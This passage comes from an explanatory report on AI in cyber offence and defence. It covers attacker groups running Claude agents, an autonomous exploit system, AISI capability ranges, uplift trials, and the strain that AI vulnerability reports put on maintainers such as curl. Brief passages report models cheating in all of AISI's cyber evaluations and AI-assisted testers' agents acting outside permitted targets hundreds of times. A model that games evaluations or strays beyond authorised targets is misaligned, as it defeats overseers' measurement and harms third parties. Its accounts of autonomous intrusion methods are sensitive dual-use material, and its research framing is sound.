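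#### GTG-10007, a group that included students

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one member was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They targeted about 50 organisations around the world. They took student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

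Their agents looked for vulnerabilities around the clock, including while the operators were away. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a security product. Another 13 agents collected public material about military and political subjects on a schedule.

The human operators mainly developed the system, read its output and carried out intrusions when it found a way in. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but says the operators focused their hands-on work entirely on victims in China. That is somewhat at odds with their agents' target lists, which included foreign governments.

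#### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several operators it suspects are affiliates and tracks them as GTG-50014. One French-speaking operator ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials developers had left inside.

These criminals often gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen credential, and let it work out how. They did not always understand the victim's systems. At one software company, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, they went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud account in about three hours.

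The largest thefts were from a technology provider, which lost more than a terabyte of data, and an airline, where the intruders reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. According to Anthropic, the intruders also claimed that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. They had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted a ransom.

#### GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist

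In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The campaign lasted a month, and the hacktivist used stolen keys for all AI access.

Agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The hacktivist also had Claude help develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. In one attack, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. They then built a search engine, filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

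This case supports the idea that AI can let one person do the work of a team better than any of Anthropic's other cases, but the company has no record of what the same person could have done without AI.

### An attack that ran unattended

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion with no person involved (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

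The evidence came from an exposed server that held a system called exploit_agent, which combined several agents and language models. When developers released a fix for widely used web software, the system worked out what the fix had changed, wrote an exploit for the flaw and tried it on computers that did not yet have the fix. The attackers appeared interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

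Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The server held data stolen from victims, along with separate scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors. The published details do not establish how much of the data came from the automated system rather than the scripts.

Google's wording is also narrower than "from beginning to end". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes the company as saying that attackers had automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". After breaking in, attackers usually still have to find valuable data, take it and profit from it. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, describes the threat level Google announced as one where AI carries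 out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is involved.

These descriptions are compatible if "no person" refers to when the system is running. Somebody still had to build exploit_agent, give it access to AI models and choose the kinds of software it would attack. It was described as a "pilot" in a note in its settings, so it may have been an early trial.

The claim to be first also applies only to attacks by criminals or spies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no human attacker was directing them either.

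Google had a commercial interest in the findings, which *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents together with the company's own AI defence product. The server is still stronger evidence than a statistical estimate of autonomy, because investigators could examine the system itself.

A model can wrongly claim to have found a serious flaw, a problem that slowed GTG-1002. A system like this partly avoids that problem by running the exploit to see whether it works. AI still produces many bad exploits. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them.

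### Whether sophistication still identifies the attacker

Investigators have often treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state or another well-funded organisation. Custom malware, new exploits and many simultaneous break-ins used to require a team of specialists. Anthropic argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because a lone hacktivist, financially motivated criminals and a Russian espionage group all ran large campaigns with similar methods. In its view, these attackers now differ mainly in their goals.

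Anthropic's few cases are enough to show that a sophisticated attack need not come from a state, but not how often one comes from somebody else. Suppose that ten operations a year used to look sophisticated, and states ran nine of them. If AI raised the number run by others from one to two, while states still ran nine, guessing that a state was behind a sophisticated attack would be right about 82% of the time. If AI raised that number to nine, the guess would be right only half the time.

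The selection of cases makes this hard to judge. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They probably leave out ordinary criminals who used Claude and achieved nothing, as well as skilled groups that Anthropic failed to notice. The next section covers a larger set of 832 banned accounts.

Each AI company also sees only the activity on its own services. Anthropic can study an attacker's requests to Claude, but it may miss work that the attacker did by hand or with another company's model. Its estimate of how much AI contributed to an operation could therefore be too high or too low. Discoveries such as the exploit_agent server reveal more of an attacker's tools, but they only cover attackers careless enough to leave a server open.

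Investigators can still use other clues to identify attackers, as Anthropic did with language, internet addresses, working hours and choice of targets. Some of these are easy to fake (a model can write comments in any language, for example), but several independent clues together are more convincing. Sophistication was always weak evidence by itself, and these cases are a reason to give it even less weight.

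### Noise, old weaknesses and human choices

Many attackers no longer need to build a framework as GTG-1002 did. They can download one designed for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays people to try to break into its systems. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using one such framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Attackers have used another, CAIRN, against organisations including some in the US aerospace industry.

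Google says these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They generate a lot of traffic and leave traces in their code, which gives defenders a better chance of catching them. Google expects this advantage to shrink as the tools improve. GTG-20006 has already used agents to make its malware harder to detect. Anthropic says such attackers could, "at least in theory", outpace new detections.

Most of the weaknesses are familiar too. Matthews quotes John Hultquist of Google, who said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Anthropic also found stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and devices that had not been updated. A few attackers used previously unknown flaws, but no operation in its September report depended on a wholly new kind of attack. Prompt updates and better protection for credentials would have helped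 against many of these attacks, though exploit_agent shows that organisations may now have less time to install an update.

In Anthropic's cases, people still took a large part in the decisions that mattered most to them, which were choosing targets, reviewing what the agents had found and turning stolen data into money. Automation lets them apply each decision to far more victims. Anthropic expects this to make smaller organisations worth attacking, because a target that would once have taken an attacker days of work may now take only a few minutes of attention.

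## How capable the models are, and how much they help attackers

Published intrusions show that attackers can put AI to serious use. They do not show what other people could do with the same models, or what the same attackers would have managed without them. Researchers can test a model's capability by giving it a task and watching what it does. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. A more capable model does not always give more uplift. A model that can break into a network alone may add little for an expert who could have done the same, while a much weaker model might help a beginner a great deal.

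### Three kinds of test

Security puzzles, often called capture-the-flag challenges, test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. The UK's AISI has a suite of 96. The easiest are suited to someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. The puzzles show whether a model has a particular skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. They reveal little about whether it could attack a whole organisation, because the puzzle's designer has already picked the target and made sure it has a weakness to exploit.

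A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can link many steps together. The Last Ones, an AISI range, has 32 steps across about 20 machines. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake would finish all 32 steps in about 19% of runs (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it would finish in about 72%. Real models can often recover, but the arithmetic helps explain why a modest gain in reliability can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

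A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, commonly 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, which testers measure or estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mostly uses a stricter rate of 80%, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon of 16 minutes means it should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. Horizons let readers compare old and new models on one scale, but their accuracy depends on the human timings.

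### The newest results

GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level puzzles in spring 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (68.6%), GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Computing's earlier *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives 73% for the same Mythos model, so a gap of a few points between models means little.

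The range results cover harder networks and later models.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | Budget or cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of about $168 |
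| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median of about $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |

An earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and the newer version completed it in six. The improvement could be luck, because ten runs give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. However, the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

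AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a tougher test, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route into it, so the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

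GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate there is at least 78%. The runs are much weaker evidence of how often the model would get into a different network, because they all attacked the same one.

There is little evidence on how the models compare with humans. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Some news coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but the building time doesn't show how long a human would take to break into it.

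Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, tried GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in targets including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Average success on multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty group. The groups are based on imperfect predictions of difficulty, and both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones.

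OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6.2 models, published on 17 November, rates both as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. AISI believes its Zero Energy results support the rating. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, so it is better defended than some companies but less well defended than the best-protected systems.

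### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy's most important omission is a team of defenders. It has automated security controls, but nobody watched the network or responded to the attack, so a model did not need to avoid notice. An intruder on a live network who sets off an alarm may lose access within minutes. Irregular's tests suggest that this matters, because GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in almost everything except evasion, where their averages were nearly the same (52% against 51%).

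The models also had a head start on Zero Energy because a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. It was as if an earlier intruder had already gained a foothold, though the models still had no login details. The older ranges start the models inside the network by design and contain weaknesses planted for them to find, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that a way through exists. Some of the successes may not have been genuine, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

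Other features of the tests hold the models back, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI uses a simple harness, and its results on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a better harness and more tokens could probably get further. On Zero Energy, the models had no internet access. The network also had no cloud systems or real users, which made it simpler to navigate but left fewer ways in, since the models couldn't trick anyone into giving up a password.

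AISI had switched off safeguards that an attacker using the public version of a model would face. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests with prompts designed to defeat those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy results therefore measure what the model can do, not what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could get from it.

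### How fast capability has grown

According to the UK government, the best models in 2023 completed fewer than 9% of the tasks AISI rates as suitable for an apprentice. By 2025 they completed about half, and that year a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

Time horizons allow a more precise estimate of how fast the models are improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend.

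This estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a pre-Mythos doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The task times are a bigger weakness, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those. The estimate is supported by results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work more broadly. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from those results.

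By May 2026, the puzzles had become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable with older models. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Zero Energy was meant to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can't measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the later results confirm that capability is still rising quickly but don't show whether the doubling time has shortened again.

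AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on puzzles, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI did not assume that open-weight models would catch up as quickly with the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gap matters because attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it where no provider can monitor its use.

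### What 832 banned accounts can show

Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from the companies whose models they misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. From the accounts it had banned, Anthropic chose those it knew enough about to match their activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, so they are not a random sample.

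Malware development was the most common use, found in 560 accounts (67.3%). Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to spread from one machine to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement). The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Four in five accounts used Claude Code.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score, which adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations more easily.

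A change of that size in 832 accounts is very unlikely to be chance, but better detection could have produced it without any change in the attackers. Suppose that 300 low-risk and 300 medium-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk group and 100 of the medium-risk group in the first half, a third of the banned accounts would be medium risk. If it caught 200 and 250 in the second half, the share would rise to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. More capable models could also have raised the scores, because the model's contribution is part of the score.

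Some of the other findings partly reflect how the risk score was built. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, but it is also among the activities the score weights most heavily. The analysis found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, with skill accounting for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a poor guide to how much AI helps an attacker, but the score measures how worrying a case is rather than how much the attacker gained.

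The analysis does not include similar attackers who did not use AI, so it cannot measure uplift, meaning how much more harm Claude enabled these people to do. It is good evidence of what they wanted from Claude. Guru and colleagues suggest that a range of 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. But investigators then usually had to infer an attacker's methods from traces on victims' systems, whereas Anthropic can see the attacker's own requests, including those for techniques that never worked or that nobody used.

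### Experiments with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Everyone attempted three complete attack chains.

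Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting the attack than with carrying out the rest of it. Half of those with AI also ran into refusals.

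A statistically insignificant result does not prove that AI made no difference. If a trial had 40 novices in each group and about half of them completed the chain, chance alone could produce a gap of 20 points, so the trial would miss all but very large effects.

The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. People using a chatbot had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The difference probably came from both better models and the harness, which let the model run commands itself.

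This second study had no human participants, so its claim about novices is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the researchers did little beyond dealing with stalled processes. But they would have recognized a stalled process or a finished attack, and a real novice might not. In one case, a model also had an easier task because it used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

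*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people with a coding agent, but the 40 participants were not novices. The researchers paired them by penetration testing experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical network.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | AI agent alone |
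|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the participant with AI outscored the one without it, which is strong evidence that AI helps people who already know something about the work. But it did not entirely replace expertise. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, and the agent on its own found plenty of weaknesses but never got past the outer part of the network. A more capable model might have. Participants with AI also strayed outside the permitted targets 505 times, compared with 8 times for the others. Criminals have no such limits, but that much stray activity could make an intruder easier to notice.

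It remains unclear whether beginners or experts gain more. The RAND trial provides weak evidence that beginners do. In a Hack The Box competition, however, experienced teams using AI saw large gains while less skilled ones did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The competition compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, but the teams were not randomly assigned, so those that chose AI may have differed in other ways.

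Attack statistics do not settle how much AI helps attackers either. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attacks might still rise, or they might have risen already without victims noticing or reporting them. Even a clear rise would not show how much of it was due to AI.

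None of these studies measures what a novice can do with a current coding agent against a defended network. That would take a randomised trial in which several hundred beginners, some with the agent and some without, attack a network while a security team tries to stop them. The trial would need to record how many got in and how many were caught. Running it with the model's safeguards on and off would show how much they limit what beginners can do. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

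## Finding and fixing vulnerabilities before they are exploited

Defenders can run the same models on their own software, and unlike attackers, they can change it. Finding a vulnerability protects users only after someone confirms that it is real, reports it to the maintainers, and writes and releases a fix, and users install the new version. AI has made discovery much faster, but the later steps still depend heavily on people, and a backlog is growing, especially of reports waiting to be confirmed.

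### Discovery

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems, which searched open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws.

Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find vulnerabilities and a system called CodeMender to fix them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. In 2025, the company announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found, and 72 fixes that CodeMender had contributed to open-source projects over six months.

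The number of vulnerabilities found with AI grew quickly in 2026, and the Firefox browser is the clearest case. In February, Anthropic spent two weeks searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, its developer. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, 22 of which were security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that this was almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

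Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model found. Including bugs found by other methods, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs that month, according to VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420, so the monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

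The official list of fixes for Firefox 150 credits Claude with only three CVEs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* infers that many of the 271 were probably minor. They may have been, but Mozilla often groups many similar bugs under one CVE, so the CVE count is a poor guide to severity. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of the flaws. If so, the model's main contribution was finding them much sooner. Some of the April total was a backlog of old bugs, one of them 20 years old, and the rate may fall once the backlog is gone.

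### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its Mythos models to search important software for vulnerabilities. A month later, these organisations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

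The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic raised the total for April to July to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. Anthropic had verified another 5,500 through its own scans of open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic's public records don't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes.

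The open-source scans are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks findings through each stage. The May update included separate figures for severe flaws.

| Stage | All severities, 2 November 2026 | High or critical, 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 | 6,202 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside security firms | 6,376 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 1,587 |
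| Confirmed as high or critical | Not given | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 530 |
| Fix released | 629 | 75 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model finds, before anyone has checked it. Reported findings may also be unconfirmed. Of the 5,087 reported by November, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for them. Many confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

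The dashboard reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real. But the firms have reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and the rate for the rest may be higher or lower. The rate also counts bugs that were already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. It is therefore a better measure of whether the bugs exist than of how many findings are new and useful.

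Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Anthropic prioritizes reporting the findings that look most serious, so this sample was not typical. In May, Claude had rated only 27% of all its open-source candidates high or critical. Still, the comparison suggests that a large share of the flaws Claude calls severe are less serious than it claims.

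#### The argument over how many fixes there are

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and has become Glasswing's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and says that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. These numbers come from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which lists 217 as "fixed". The dashboard counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not they replied to the report. That broader count rose by 208, from 421 in September to 629 in November.

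VulnCheck also reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase mainly shows that Anthropic had counted many bugs more than once. Some of those repeats had already reached maintainers, so Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings in November. VulnCheck argues instead that findings sat unreported for so long that other people found the same flaws first. This does happen. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

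Even by the broader count, most reported flaws have no known fix. In May, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the findings had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws at that time, of which 97, or 6%, had been fixed. By November the share fixed had doubled to 12%.

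One of Anthropic's explanations in May, that the usual 90-day period for producing a fix had only just begun, is now weaker. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The real share may be somewhat lower, because some reports were duplicates and Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

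VulnCheck found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026 by early November. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number of exploited flaws may mean that most of them are of little use to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders found and fixed serious flaws before attackers learned of them. It therefore isn't enough to establish whether Anthropic exaggerated.

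### From false reports to too many real ones

Anyone can send a vulnerability report to an open-source project, and the maintainers have to work out whether it is true. AI has changed this work at curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its security team had seven members in September 2025 and received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that most reports did not identify a real security problem and that assessing one could take anywhere from hours to several days.

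At that time many of the reports were "slop", confident AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. In early 2026, Stenberg estimated that between 30% and 70% of submissions were slop. One report named a function that was not in curl, described a crash that did not happen, and included an invented record of a debugging session. A false report takes a few minutes to produce and may occupy several maintainers before they can reject it.

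The curl project paid a bounty, a cash reward for valid reports, which gave people a reason to submit reports on the chance of being paid. According to LWN, the project first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but reporters stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It also tried shaming offenders publicly and banned them, but they could return with new accounts. In January 2026 it gave up and ended the bounty. It now asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own words.

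Large numbers of AI-assisted reports then began arriving again, but their quality had improved. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls the newer reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Ending the bounty removed one motive for sending nonsense, but better models probably explain much of the improvement, because other projects saw it too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes reports improving from unwanted slop to very good bug reports within a few months.

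Accurate reports are more work for maintainers than false ones. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, notes that better reports take longer to assess, that several people often report the same flaw because they run the same tools, and that few reports include a fix. Models are good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem. In October, curl received about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting them, according to the 24 October edition of *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), and curl had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for public notices.

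In response, curl has asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of past submissions fell below the high category (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Outsiders can now help assess reports and write fixes. But attackers can also read about a minor flaw before a fix exists, and a flaw that looks minor at first may turn out to be serious.

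#### Forty-five reports in one email

Anthropic has started offering open-source projects a free scanning service, OSS Scanner, that sends its findings without waiting for outside review. Curl signed up in late October. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 November the project received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding came with a report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Claude had rated one of the vulnerabilities medium and the other 44 low, so it had not exaggerated their severity in the way Garrity found elsewhere.

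VulnCheck reports that curl had published 34 of the findings by 9 November. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity and not yet decided on nine. It therefore accepted 24% of the 25 it had decided on, far below the dashboard's 94.2%. The count comes from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that KIberblick could not see.

Both rates can be right. Outside firms had checked the findings behind the 94.2%, but nobody had checked curl's. The firms also ask mainly whether a bug is real, while curl's team asks whether an attacker could use it to harm somebody. The same difference appeared in May, when Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers accepted one as a low-severity flaw and classed three as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug. Curl is also among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so it may have fewer easy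 flaws left than most projects, which would lower its acceptance rate.

### Writing and releasing the fix

Curl's maintainers usually fix a vulnerability quickly once they have confirmed it, but other projects take longer. In May, severe flaws that Mythos Preview had found took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

Companies can fix vulnerabilities faster in their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source programme had recorded by November. Anthropic says the difference is largely because companies control the code they are fixing, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and private disclosure.

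AI can write many of these fixes, but people still have to check them. According to SecurityWeek, Claude Security suggests a patch for each flaw, and a person must approve it before it is used. A patch can block one attack but leave a similar one possible, or it can create a new flaw. Models that write insecure code can also write insecure patches. Suggested patches may save maintainers the time needed to write a fix, but writing fixes was never the slowest step for curl.

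TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits are for patching known flaws, automating scans and fixes, and developing designs that remove whole classes of attack. They pay for the use of Claude but not for maintainers' time, which is in shorter supply, so they will help most if the projects that receive them can automate some of the checking.

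Checking findings before sending them can also reduce the burden on maintainers. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that verifies every finding and sends the maintainer a demonstration of the flaw. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. These figures are self-reported, and nobody knows whether the fix rate would stay as high with a hundred times as many reports. KIberblick acknowledges that its method is slow and limits how many findings it can send.

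### Installing the fix, and what it tells attackers

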